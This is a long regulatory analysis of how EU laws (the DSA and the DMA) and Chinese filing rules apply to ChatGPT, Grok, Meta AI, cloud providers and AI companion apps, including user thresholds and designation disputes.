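An online platform is a hosting service that also makes users' information available to the public at their request. Lorente and Gardhouse think ChatGPT also meets this definition because of custom GPTs. These are versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up with their own instructions and files and can publish for any registered user to find. Ordinary prompts don't make ChatGPT an online platform, because they are private, and neither do shared links to conversations, because only people who have the link can see them.

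Philipp Hacker and colleagues argued in 2023 that large generative models aren't hosting services. Users ask for information, but the model writes it, so the company isn't storing something a user provided. They cited a Court of Justice ruling about eBay, under which a company can lose its status as a host if it stops being neutral, for instance by promoting its sellers' offers. A company whose model writes the text is much more involved in the content than one that promotes sellers' offers.

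Lorente and Gardhouse accept that a model's output isn't hosted content, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. They base their argument on the prompts and custom GPT instructions that users write and OpenAI stores. The argument seems right for custom GPTs, and it fits the General Court's view that Zalando hosted its sellers' descriptions even though it edited them.

The difficulty is deciding which users to count. Custom GPTs are one feature of ChatGPT, and OpenAI hasn't said how many people use them. If 20 million people in the EU did, and only they counted, ChatGPT would be a platform well below the threshold. Lorente and Gardhouse would instead count everyone who submits a prompt, arguing that the law counts anyone who asks a platform to host information. That would make a minor feature the reason for counting the whole audience. It is also hard to reconcile with the Zalando ruling,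 which lets a company count only part of its audience if it can reliably separate that part. OpenAI can presumably tell from its logs which conversations involve a custom GPT.

The label could also affect who is liable for what ChatGPT writes. Under the DSA, a host isn't liable for illegal material that a user provided, as long as the host doesn't know about it and removes it promptly once it does. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that calling ChatGPT a platform would have given OpenAI this protection, by implying that ChatGPT's output is other people's material. Suppose ChatGPT falsely tells users that a local politician took bribes. The politician can sue OpenAI directly if the text is OpenAI's own, but if OpenAI is only a host, it could reply that it removed the claim as soon as it heard about it.

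Stan's concern is reasonable but somewhat overstated. The protection depends on who provided the information, not on the category's name, and even under Lorente and Gardhouse's theory, OpenAI would be protected only for material that users wrote. Labelling ChatGPT a platform would have given OpenAI an extra argument in court, though perhaps not a winning one. Even with the search engine label, OpenAI could still call itself a host if search engines are hosting services.

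### Conversations without a web search

The designation clearly applies when ChatGPT searches the web, but it may not apply when ChatGPT answers from what it learned in training. Stan cites an example from Politico in which a request for the names of the candidates in a local election should fall under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not.

This gap, if it exists, is serious because the mental-health harms that OpenAI measured arise mainly in conversation. Someone who is becoming delusional, or too attached to a chatbot, is usually not asking it to look things up. Search and conversation also mix in the same chat. A user might write 20 messages about her depression, and ChatGPT might search for a nearby clinic after the twelfth. It would be odd if OpenAI had to assess the risks of that one answer but could ignore the other 19.

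MLex reported that a cross-party group of EU lawmakers asked the Commission in early 2026 whether search and conversation were one service or two, and whether treating them separately would leave gaps. The August announcement did not settle the matter.

Lorente and Gardhouse would treat ChatGPT as a search engine even when it doesn't search. Developers train language models on much of the public internet, and some research suggests that a model looks up stored facts in a way that resembles retrieval from an index. The result is also similar for users, who ask a question and get an answer. This is the weakest part of their case, because Article 3(j) requires searches of websites, and a model that answers from its training doesn't search any. Their reading would also cover a small language model running on a laptop with no internet connection.

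Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest a better route through Article 34, which requires a designated company to assess risks from its service and its "related systems". They think the chat function could count as one. The Commission uses similar words in its announcement, where it claims the power to investigate the functionalities behind the service and "any related system". However, the Commission has taken a narrower approach before, when it designated Snapchat for its social network but not for its messaging.

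The comparison with Snapchat is loose, because a private message on Snapchat comes from another person, while the same model can write both ChatGPT's search answers and its ordinary conversation. If that model flatters people or leans to one side politically, it will probably do so in both, and OpenAI could hardly assess one without learning about the other. It is less clear whether OpenAI's duties cover features that matter mostly in conversation, such as ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats or its alerts to parents. OpenAI's first risk assessment will show how broadly the company interprets its duties, and the Commission can investigate if it finds that interpretation too narrow.

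### Whom to count when the model decides to search

The DSA counts a person as a search engine's user if they submit a query and see information that the engine has indexed. Nearly everyone who types something into Google does this. In ChatGPT, the model often decides whether to search, so users may not know whether they have used the search function. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a 2025 estimate that ChatGPT runs a search for 46% of queries. They would count all of ChatGPT's users, because search is available to everyone and the model may start a search at any time.

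OpenAI counts only people who use its search features. By that method, ChatGPT search averaged about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to 30 September 2026, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. That is 17% more than the figure on which the designation was based.

The two methods might give similar results for ChatGPT. If every prompt had a 46% chance of starting a search, 95% of the people who sent five prompts in a month would have started at least one search. But searches are spread less evenly across users than this assumes. Someone who uses ChatGPT only to tidy up emails might never start one. Vermeulen and Lemoine call the 159.1 million "only a slice" of ChatGPT's users in the EU.

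The difference could decide whether a smaller chatbot counts as a very large online search engine. Suppose one has 60 million monthly users in the EU, and 80% of them trigger at least one search a month. It has 48 million search users, so the Commission must designate it. If the developer then makes the model search less often and the share drops to 70%, the count falls to 42 million, below the threshold. The chatbot has as many users as before, but more of its answers lack current sources.

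A company can also enter the class by accident. If a developer adds web search to a chatbot with 60 million users, the chatbot could pass the threshold within months without gaining any users. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* warns that companies often notice such a change only after they have published their user numbers.

### Grok and the audience of X

An AI feature inside a designated service can fall under the DSA even if the feature has fewer than 45 million users, because the service itself already meets that threshold. The Commission said in October 2025 that large AI models could fall under the DSA if a company built them into a designated service, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*. For example, if only 100,000 people in the EU used a chatbot on X, X would still have to include the chatbot in its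 risk assessment.

Although this rule is based on user numbers, it can apply before a feature has any users, because a designated platform must assess any feature with a critical impact before releasing it. ChatGPT, by contrast, had well over 100 million users in the EU before the Commission designated it.

X's use of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, shows how much this depends on the platform complying with the law. X began building Grok into its platform in 2024, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok to alter photographs of real people, including children, to make them appear undressed or in sexual poses. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of sexual abuse images of children at 23,000 or more, citing research by the Center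 for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions, and whether it sent the Commission a risk assessment before adding them (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission said the risks "seem to have materialised". If X skipped the assessment, as the Commission suspects, the duty began at the right time but had no effect, because nobody enforced it until the images had spread.

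The Commission also widened an older investigation to cover X's switch to a recommendation system based on Grok, according to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*. Röttger and colleagues' definition of reach would leave out people who only scroll through a feed that Grok has arranged. The DSA still covers the recommendation system because it is part of X, whether or not anyone talks to the model.

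Relying on the host platform can leave a gap because the same AI may be available elsewhere. On 9 January, X limited Grok's image tools on the platform to paying subscribers, but similar functions were still available on Grok's own website, according to Creatives Unite's *EU Orders X to Preserve Data Amid Sexualised Deepfakes Furore*. The Commission's designation, and the extra duties that come with it, cover X but not that website, where users can still go to make such images.

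The investigation still appeared to be open in early December 2026. Vergnolle treats it as a test of whether the EU can enforce its existing rules, and asks whether the EU needs new ones. A new EU ban on AI tools that undress people in pictures also took effect in early December, and it applies no matter how many users a tool has. For harm this clear, a ban makes more sense than a user threshold, because such a tool is unacceptable even with few users.

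X is also fighting an earlier DSA decision, not about Grok, that fined it €120 million in December 2025 for matters including poor advertising transparency. X and Musk have asked the General Court to annul the decision, and in September 2026 the American government applied to intervene on their side, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026).

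### AI Overviews, Meta's assistant and WhatsApp

Google's AI Overviews come under the DSA because they are part of Google Search. The main worry about them, unlike Grok, is that news sites could lose many of their readers. Lorente and Gardhouse cite research in which people who saw an AI summary were almost half as likely to click on a link as people who didn't. The DSA treats harm to media pluralism as a systemic risk. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group, is using the right to request internal data to study whether the summaries cause such harm. Researchers will be able to make the same kind of request about ChatGPT.

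Meta offers its assistant, Meta AI, inside Facebook and Instagram. Both are designated platforms, so Meta should include the assistant in their risk assessments. Meta has also begun to let people share their conversations with the assistant publicly. Lorente and Gardhouse think this could make the assistant an online platform in its own right, because those conversations become content that users publish.

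WhatsApp is less straightforward because its designation in January 2026 is based only on Channels, which by then had 51.7 million monthly users in the EU. A chat with Meta AI in WhatsApp takes place in the messaging part of the app, so the designation probably doesn't cover it. If the user asked Meta AI the same question on Instagram, the stricter rules would apply.

The Commission can designate one part of an app and leave out the rest, as it did with WhatsApp. This works for WhatsApp because Channels are separate from private chats, and people know which of the two they are using. In ChatGPT, search and conversation share a text box and often appear in the same answer. OpenAI can still use its logs to count search users separately, but it would be much harder to assess the risks of search separately from those of conversation.

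### Who supervises AI in designated services

Designation under the DSA also affects who enforces the AI Act, because the Digital Omnibus put the Commission's AI Office in sole charge of AI in designated services. This power has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

This probably changes little for ChatGPT, because the AI Office also supervises systems built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group, and OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and its models. The change matters more when a designated platform uses another company's model. If Zalando built a shopping assistant on a licensed model, the AI Office would supervise it because of the size of Zalando's audience, while a national authority would supervise an identical assistant at a smaller shop.

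CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions, including AI in products that have their own safety laws, certain high-risk systems, and AI used by banks, courts, police and border agencies. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, confirms that national authorities supervise these.

The Commission therefore enforces both laws against ChatGPT, and works with Ireland's media regulator on the DSA because OpenAI's European company is in Dublin. The laws overlap. Recital 118 of the AI Act says that when a model is built into a designated service, the company's work under the DSA should generally count towards the matching duties in the AI Act, unless the model has significant systemic risks that the DSA doesn't cover. Help with building biological weapons is a likely example, since the DSA's list of risks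 was written for platforms and search engines.

### OpenAI and other chatbots in December 2026

OpenAI does not appear to have challenged its designation. A company has two months and ten days to bring a case, so the deadline was probably around 10 November, but a new case can take some weeks to become public. OpenAI had been reporting user numbers for ChatGPT search under the DSA's general rules, which would have made it awkward to argue that the service wasn't a search engine.

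No other chatbot appears to have been designated as a service of its own by early December. Several companies' AI is nevertheless inside the class through a host:

| AI | Inside a designated service | As a separate app or website |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | – | Designated as a search engine |
| Gemini | AI Overviews in Google Search | Not designated |
| Grok | Chatbot and recommendations on X | Not designated |
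| Meta AI | Assistant in Facebook and Instagram | Not designated |
| Claude | – | Not designated |

Gemini is the most obvious candidate for the next designation. Alphabet said in October 2026 that the Gemini app had more than a billion monthly users worldwide, so it would pass the threshold if 4.5% of them were in the EU and used it to search the web. Claude can also search the web, and the Commission's reasoning about ChatGPT would apply to it if enough people in the EU used that function.

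## The Digital Markets Act and market power in AI

The number of people who use ChatGPT's search could eventually bring OpenAI under a second EU law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA). The DMA is a competition law for "gatekeepers", companies that other businesses depend on to reach their customers. By April 2026 the European Commission had designated seven gatekeepers for 23 services, none of which was a chatbot, according to its *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026).

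### The gatekeeper test

Article 3 of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) sets three conditions for designation and presumes that a company meets each one if its numbers are high enough:

| Condition | Numbers that create the presumption |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and the same service in at least three member states |
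| An important gateway between businesses and end users | At least 45 million monthly active end users and 10,000 yearly active business users in the EU in the last financial year |
| An entrenched and durable position | The same user numbers in each of the last three financial years |

The test applies only to ten listed kinds of "core platform service", which include online marketplaces, search engines, social networks, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing. A company that meets all the thresholds has two months to notify the Commission, which then has 45 working days to designate it. The company must comply within six months of designation.

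The DMA's threshold of 10,000 business users counts only businesses that were active during the year and used the service to supply their own customers, whereas the AI Act's counts registered business users. The meaning of "active" depends on the service. On a marketplace, a seller counts if it listed at least one item. For a search engine, a business counts if its website is in the index, even if it has never dealt with the search company. Any general search engine will therefore pass 10,000 easily.

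Unlike the DSA, the DMA lets a company above the thresholds argue that, exceptionally, it still isn't a gatekeeper. The Commission can reject weak arguments immediately or open an investigation, which it should try to finish within five months. By April 2026 it had received 15 rebuttals, of which it accepted seven outright, rejected three and investigated five, according to its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026). For example, it accepted that Gmail and Outlook.com weren't important gateways, partly because email runs on open standards.

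The Commission can also designate a company that misses the thresholds, if an investigation shows that it meets the three underlying conditions. It can consider the company's size, its user numbers, its access to data and how hard it is for customers to leave. It should try to finish the investigation within 12 months.

### Whether OpenAI could become a gatekeeper for search

Generative AI isn't on the DMA's list of services, but search engines are. Vermeulen and Lemoine think a gatekeeper designation "no longer looks far-fetched" after the DSA designation in August 2026, though they call the test for it heavier.

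The DMA's definition of a search engine fits ChatGPT search slightly better than the DSA's. It covers any "digital service" that searches the web in the required way, so OpenAI couldn't avoid it by arguing that ChatGPT isn't an intermediary. The DMA also explicitly treats "a direct answer" as a search result.

OpenAI easily passes the DMA's size test. The test can use an estimate of fair market value for companies without publicly traded shares, and investors valued OpenAI at about $500 billion in October 2025.

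It also has enough end users. ChatGPT search had 120.4 million monthly users in the EU in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *EU considers classifying ChatGPT as a search engine under the DSA*, and 185.6 million by OpenAI's latest count. These figures are for the DSA, but the DMA count should be similar because it includes anyone who makes at least one query in a month. OpenAI might dispute the number of business users because ChatGPT partly relies on other companies' search indexes. That argument would probably fail if OpenAI's own index covered even 10,000 European business websites.

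The three-year requirement is the main obstacle. OpenAI launched ChatGPT search at the end of October 2024, so the service almost certainly didn't average 45 million users that year. If it passed the threshold in 2025 and stays above it, 2027 will be the third year. OpenAI would then have until about the end of February 2028 to notify the Commission, which would have until early May to decide. The duties would begin around November 2028, four years after the launch.

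The Commission could act sooner by designating OpenAI on qualitative grounds, one of which is that the company will foreseeably become entrenched. If the Commission relied on that ground, it could impose only some of the DMA's duties. *How ChatGPT might force the EU to rethink its gatekeeper rules* (Bertuzzi, 2025) mentions data separation and non-preferential treatment among the duties OpenAI could face as a gatekeeper. The shorter list for companies that aren't yet entrenched includes neither of these, but it does include letting users take their data elsewhere.

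OpenAI could also cite a good precedent in a rebuttal. In February 2024 the Commission decided not to designate Microsoft's Bing, although Bing had passed the user thresholds. Google Search is still the only designated search engine. ChatGPT search now has more EU users than Bing but only about half as many as Google. It would also be strange to treat OpenAI both as a challenger that can get Google's search data and as an entrenched gatekeeper. OpenAI's argument will get weaker if ChatGPT keeps growing.

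### ChatGPT as a virtual assistant

The Commission may prefer another category, the virtual assistant, which the DMA defines as software that processes requests or questions and, on that basis, "provides access to other services or controls connected physical devices". A chatbot that only writes text doesn't fit this definition, but one that books a hotel through another company's app probably does. As OpenAI adds agents and links to other companies' products, more of ChatGPT will meet the definition.

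This category could include people who never trigger a web search, so OpenAI might reach three years above 45 million users sooner. But the business users would be developers who make their software available through the assistant, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many of them are in the EU.

The categories also make it harder to count users. A company must not split up a service to stay below the thresholds, but it must count integrated services separately if they belong to different categories or if people use them for different purposes. OpenAI might therefore have to count users of ChatGPT as a search engine separately from users of ChatGPT as an assistant.

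### Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure

The DMA has covered cloud computing from the start, but none of the large cloud companies notified the Commission in 2023 because, they said, they were below the thresholds. Kirkwood (2026), citing Bloomberg in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud*, explains that individual users are hard to count because most of the companies' business comes from contracts with large organisations.

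The counting rules also make it harder for a cloud company to reach the DMA's user thresholds. Suppose a travel company runs its booking site on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and 20 million Europeans visit the site each month. Those visitors are using the travel site rather than AWS, and Amazon may not know who they are. On a plain reading, the travel company doesn't count as a business user either, because the DMA counts only businesses that provide their own cloud services on Amazon's infrastructure. A cloud company could therefore have 50,000 corporate customers and still fall short of the threshold of 10,000 business users. Counting the users of an AI model sold through an API raises a similar problem.

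On 18 November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into AWS and Microsoft's Azure on qualitative grounds. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Giants’ Cloud Power Probed as EU Weighs Inclusion in DMA* (2025) reports that the investigations followed several major cloud outages. In its preliminary findings in June 2026, the Commission said that AI tools and partnerships had become decisive when businesses choose a cloud provider, according to SCL's *European Commission says Amazon and Microsoft cloud services may fall within* (2026). The Commission expected AWS and Azure to keep much of the extra demand that AI creates.

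The Commission designated AWS and Azure under the Digital Markets Act on 8 December 2026. It found that they were the two largest cloud services in the EU, had led the market for nearly two decades and used proprietary technology that makes it hard for businesses to leave. Large investments in AI reinforce this position, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*. Amazon said it would go to court, and Microsoft complained that the Commission had left out Google Cloud (Faisal, 2026, *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers*). Kirkwood puts world market shares at about 28% for AWS, 21% for Azure and 14% for Google.

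The qualitative route covered AWS and Azure, which the user counts had missed, but the decision took 385 days, compared with 67 days for Amazon's shop under the DSA. The two services have until June 2027 to comply.

Some of the duties suit cloud services well. The companies must let customers move their data and must not restrict switching between software products that run on their clouds, which could help a business replace one AI model with another. Kirkwood notes that legislators wrote few of the other duties with cloud computing in mind. A third investigation is still examining whether the duties need to change, and the Commission must report by May 2027.

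### What the 2026 review decided about AI

In April 2026 the European Commission published its first review of the DMA and concluded that the law didn't need amending. It also decided to keep the designation criteria, according to its question-and-answer document *DMA Review*.

The Commission had asked companies and the public about AI. Many respondents wanted it to enforce the existing rules strictly. Many others wanted a new category for generative AI, or a definition of search engines that explicitly includes it. A smaller group, which included gatekeepers and their affiliates, said that competition in AI was strong and regulation premature.

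The Commission's answer was closest to the first group's. The Act already covers AI inside a designated service, such as AI Overviews in Google Search. The Commission has also opened proceedings on how Google must give rival AI services access to Android features. It will consider whether some AI services count as virtual assistants and whether to investigate adding AI to the Act's list of services. Such an investigation can take 18 months, and the Parliament and the Council would then have to change the law.

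### Market power and safety

The DMA addresses two problems. The European Commission describes one as a lack of contestability, meaning that rivals can't overcome the barriers to challenging a gatekeeper. The other is unfairness, where a gatekeeper uses its position to take a disproportionate advantage from the businesses that depend on it. The DMA could apply if ChatGPT favoured OpenAI's own shopping service over a better one, but it wouldn't cover bad answers to people who mention suicide, even if every chatbot user in Europe used ChatGPT.

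The two kinds of harm overlap when many organisations depend on one supplier. Kirkwood describes a Microsoft outage from 12 to 14 November 2026 that affected government services, healthcare, schools and policing. The same could happen with an AI model. If 200 hospitals, each with 500 staff, used one AI system to decide which patients to see first, it would have only 100,000 users, far below 45 million, but a bad update could affect all 200 hospitals at once.

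A safety law with a market-power trigger could cover that system. It could require the supplier to test updates at a few hospitals first, give notice before withdrawing a model and help customers prepare a backup. The DMA's duties help less directly. They make it easier to switch suppliers, but a hospital can't do that in the middle of an outage.

A market-share trigger would be hard to apply because a supplier's share depends on how the market is defined. The same supplier might have 80% of the market for hospital triage software and 0.1% of the market for AI. Companies would dispute the definition, as they do in ordinary competition cases. The DMA avoids much of this by listing services and counting users, but legislators writing a fixed list can't anticipate every new product. For example, the EU adopted the DMA in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

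Like a user count, a market-power trigger would miss a dangerous model from a small company, or one that escapes its developer's control before release. It would mostly cover large companies, several of which already have safety duties because their models exceed the compute threshold.

Some competition duties could create new risks. An AI assistant that can read messages and control apps on a phone is more useful, but it can also do more damage if it malfunctions or someone hijacks it. The DMA lets gatekeepers take necessary and proportionate measures to protect their systems when they open them to rivals. The Commission has to judge whether a refusal to give access is a real security measure or an excuse to keep a competitor out.

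### Whether to extend the DMA to AI

The best argument for adding generative AI to the list is that waiting may make the problem harder to fix. The European Commission accepts that parts of the AI industry have the features that produced gatekeepers elsewhere, including economies of scale, network effects and companies that own several stages of production. Gatekeepers are also expanding into AI through acquisitions, and the vast majority of those they reported in 2025 concerned AI. A test that requires three years of high user numbers may apply only after new competitors can no longer enter the market.

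Opponents can point out that the market still changes quickly. ChatGPT became a serious rival to Google within a few years, and Google's Gemini app has since grown quickly. Gatekeepers have an obvious interest in making this argument, as rivals and publishers do in opposing it. Gemini's growth supports both sides, because it shows that OpenAI has strong competition, but from a company that is already a gatekeeper.

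The case for a new category is weaker while the Commission has options it hasn't tried. It could designate an AI service as a virtual assistant, or use the qualitative route as it did for cloud computing. Neither option would work for a company that only sells access to its model through an API, if that service doesn't count as a virtual assistant or cloud computing. If such a company became hard for businesses to replace, the Commission would need a new category to designate it.

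## China's rules for services that can influence public opinion

In China, a company usually has to satisfy officials before it opens a chatbot to the public. In the EU, by contrast, ChatGPT's search function had been open to the public for nearly two years when the Commission designated it under the DSA. The Chinese requirement applies to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", which roughly means that they could shape what the public thinks or get people to act together. It doesn't depend on the number of users. Since July 2026 China has also had a numerical trigger, but only for AI companions and similar services.

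### The 2018 definition

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of online content, defined the phrase in provisions that took effect on 30 November 2018. *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (Creemers, 2018) translates them in full. Article 2 lists forums, blogs, chat rooms, group messaging, short videos, live streaming and several similar services. It also covers any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or that could "incite the public to engage in specific activities". A forum meets this definition whatever its size, even if it is new and has only 50 members.

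Under Article 3, a company must assess the security of such a service when:

- it launches the service, or adds functions of this kind to an existing one
- new technology greatly changes the service's influence on opinion or its power to mobilise people
- the number of users increases markedly, with the same effect
- illegal or harmful information has spread and the company's existing measures can't easily contain it
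- the authorities tell it to in writing

Growth in users has been a trigger since 2018, but the provisions don't say how much growth is enough. Growth also matters only if it greatly changes the service's influence, and the company makes that judgement first. A forum that grew from one million members to three million could argue that it was already influential. The company must submit its report before a launch or a change in technology, and within 30 working days in the other cases.

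The company can do the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it. It has to check, among other things, whether it has enough staff to review content, verifies users' real identities, keeps records of what they post and can help the police and security agencies. Officials review the assessment report, and they can order a new assessment or inspect the company.

### From forums to chatbots

Later rules reused the phrase for AI. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk, traces this history using official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. In March 2022 the phrase appeared in rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that decides which posts or videos a person sees. A company whose recommendation service had these attributes had to carry out a security assessment and register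 its algorithm within ten working days of starting the service. Rules on "deep synthesis", a category that largely overlaps with generative AI, repeated both duties later that year. Article 17 of the 2023 measures on generative AI then applied them to chatbots and image generators.

A chatbot doesn't obviously fit the 2018 definition. A forum post can reach thousands of readers, while a chatbot's answer normally reaches one person in a private conversation. The best argument for including chatbots is that a model with millions of users can shift all their opinions in the same direction, which is also the concern behind the Joint Research Centre's proposal to count users. But Chinese officials don't require a large user base. According to Bit Wise, they generally treat any generative AI product open to the public as meeting the definition.

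It is less clear whether the 2018 growth trigger still applies to chatbots. Article 17 requires an assessment under "relevant state provisions" but does not name them. If these include the 2018 provisions, a chatbot with a marked increase in users might need a new assessment. An early draft of the 2023 measures did refer to an assessment introduced in 2018, but the CAC then developed a separate procedure for generative AI that focuses on the period before release.

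### Algorithm registration and model filing

Companies usually begin with the algorithm registration that the 2022 rules created. This is largely a formality, and many products need nothing more. The authorities then require a second procedure, which lawyers call large-model filing, for generative AI that the public can use.

The second procedure is much more demanding. The company submits a security self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also creates test accounts so that the provincial cyberspace office can try the model before release. If officials don't like how the model behaves, the company trains it further and they test it again, sometimes several times. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced the testing to other organisations.

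Much of this rests on practice rather than published rules. The lawyers disagreed about whether a company applies on its own initiative or waits for the CAC to ask, and whether provincial offices test models themselves or only forward the paperwork. One lawyer said practice had come first and formal law might follow.

In July 2026 the CAC published a draft revision of the main regulation on internet services, which dates from 2000. The draft would require a security assessment for any internet service with these attributes, according to 央视新闻's *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster. This would put the duty in an administrative regulation, which ranks above the rules that a single regulator issues. The public could comment until 2 August.

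### Registration or licensing

Scholars disagree about whether to call this system registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, quoted in Bit Wise, says lawyers have observed that many AI companies are "merely required to register" their assessments with local offices and don't need a licence before launch. Matt Sheehan writes that regulators came to treat registration "more like a licensing regime", because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe and secure. The disagreement matters because the government can keep a model off the market by refusing a licence, whereas a register only gives it a record of the models companies are offering.

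Sheehan's description seems more accurate for public chatbots, because officials test the model first and the company can't properly launch it until they accept the filing. Zhang's description better fits algorithm registration and the simpler procedure for applications built on someone else's model.

The filing differs from an ordinary licence in that a company can't really fail, according to one of the lawyers, because it can always adjust the model and try again. Some companies may repeat this for a long time, though, and a company that never receives a refusal may have no decision to challenge. Outsiders can't work out how often this happens because the CAC publishes only successful filings. In May 2024 the news outlet 36kr counted 305 Chinese models, of which about 45% had completed the process. Officials hadn't necessarily blocked the rest, since 60 of the 305 came from academic institutes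 that may never have planned a public release.

### 1,245 filings by October 2026

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing, and local offices had registered 955 applications that use a filed model, according to the CAC's latest totals in its 20 November notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The total at the end of June was 988, according to 第一财经's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The figures for 2025 come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

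| Date | Services filed (cumulative) | Applications registered (cumulative) |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC accepted 446 filings in 2025 and 497 in the first ten months of 2026, so the pace rose from about 37 a month to about 50. When the total was still below 200, a lawyer interviewed for Bit Wise said that the CAC was struggling to keep up and might reserve the thorough procedure for high-risk models. In August 2024, the head of the CAC promised to make filing cheaper for companies. The faster pace could mean that officials test each model less than they did in 2024, or that they have more staff and more practice.

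The filings include some AI that runs on a phone instead of on a company's servers. 新华网's *7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reports that seven such services, including Apple Intelligence, completed filing in July 2026. A duty that applies at launch is easier to apply to these services than a user threshold, because a model that answers on the device doesn't have to send requests to anyone who could count them.

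### Applications built on a filed model

In the EU, products that use someone else's model were difficult to handle in the Joint Research Centre study. China splits the duty, with the company behind the model going through the filing and the tests. A company whose application directly calls a filed model, through an API or by other means, only has to register with its local cyberspace office. In September and October 2026, there were 224 such registrations and 133 new filings.

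A tutoring company that builds on a filed chatbot can therefore avoid repeated tests on a model it didn't train and may not be able to change. If the company trains the model further, the lighter procedure might not be available, because it covers only applications that call the filed model directly.

Companies can also have more than one role. Baidu filed its ERNIE model twice, once as the provider of a consumer app and website and once as the "technology support" for business clients' products, because the deep-synthesis rules distinguish between these roles.

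An application that is already online must also display the name of the model it uses and its filing or registration number, either prominently or on its product details page. This gives the public a link from a product to the model behind it, which Röttger and colleagues found missing in Europe. A regulator could use these notices to list the registered products that depend on a particular model, and would know whom to warn if the model had a serious fault. The notices don't show how many people use each product.

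The lighter procedure is weak because an application can behave very differently from its underlying model. A developer can take a filed general-purpose model, instruct it to play a devoted girlfriend and give it a memory of every conversation. Tests on the original model would probably reveal little about how that application affects a lonely user.

### Research, internal use and business products

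Article 2 of the 2023 measures exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A university can train a model for research, and a bank can give one to its staff, without filing it.

Products for business customers are harder to classify. Bit Wise concludes that companies face much higher hurdles for consumer products, and suggests that some may focus on business customers or launch abroad first. But people in the industry said that officials read "public-facing" fairly broadly and may apply it to some products meant only for businesses. A model that outsiders can reach through an API can also count as public. The evidence for the broad reading is a few anecdotes from 2024, but it suggests that a company can't safely assume that having only business customers makes it exempt.

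A separate set of rules from spring 2026 requires outside experts to review the ethics of certain AI research, according to *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by lawyers at the firm Han Kun. One category covered is the development of models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness. Projects may skip the expert review if they already go through a filing or approval that has ethics as a condition. Other projects in this category can need the review before their systems have any public users.

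### The user threshold for AI companions

China's first user threshold written specifically for AI is in the interim measures on human-like interactive services. The CAC and four other government bodies issued the measures on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction, such as companionship or emotional support. They don't cover customer service, question answering, work assistants, education or scientific research unless these involve continuing emotional interaction.

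Article 22, as translated in the Japanese law firm シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), requires a provider to assess a service's safety and send a report to the provincial cyberspace office when the service has at least 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The same requirement applies when a provider launches a service or a related function, when new technology causes a major change, when there is a risk to national security or the public interest, and in any other case the authorities specify.

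Either number is enough to require an assessment. An app with 1.2 million accounts needs one even if only 20,000 people still use it, and so does an app with 150,000 accounts and 100,000 active users. The measures don't define an active user, but counting users should be easier than under the DSA, where much of the dispute concerns visitors without accounts. Providers must have users register and give details such as their age and an emergency contact, so they should know roughly how many people they serve.

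The threshold of 100,000 users is also very low. China had 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025 (Cao, 2026, *China records sharp rise in number of generative AI users*), about 6,000 times as many. The DSA's threshold of 45 million is 450 times as high. A companion app that would never be large enough for the DSA's strictest class could need a second assessment in China within months of launch.

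### What the second assessment covers

A provider that reaches the user threshold has to assess the same things as one that is about to launch. Article 23 has a single list for every assessment:

- the provider's safety measures
- how it handles training data
- how it recognises users in extreme distress and intervenes
- the number of users, how long they use the service and how old they are
- protection for children and elderly people
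- how it deals with complaints
- whether it has fixed serious problems found earlier
- other matters that need particular attention

Even so, the second report should be much more informative. Before launch, the provider can describe its plan for recognising a suicidal user but can't say how well the plan works, and it has no complaints or usage times to report. By the time it reaches 100,000 active users, it has real cases. If 0.15% of them showed signs of emotional reliance, as OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT's weekly users, that would be 150 people, compared with probably one or two in a trial with 1,000 users.

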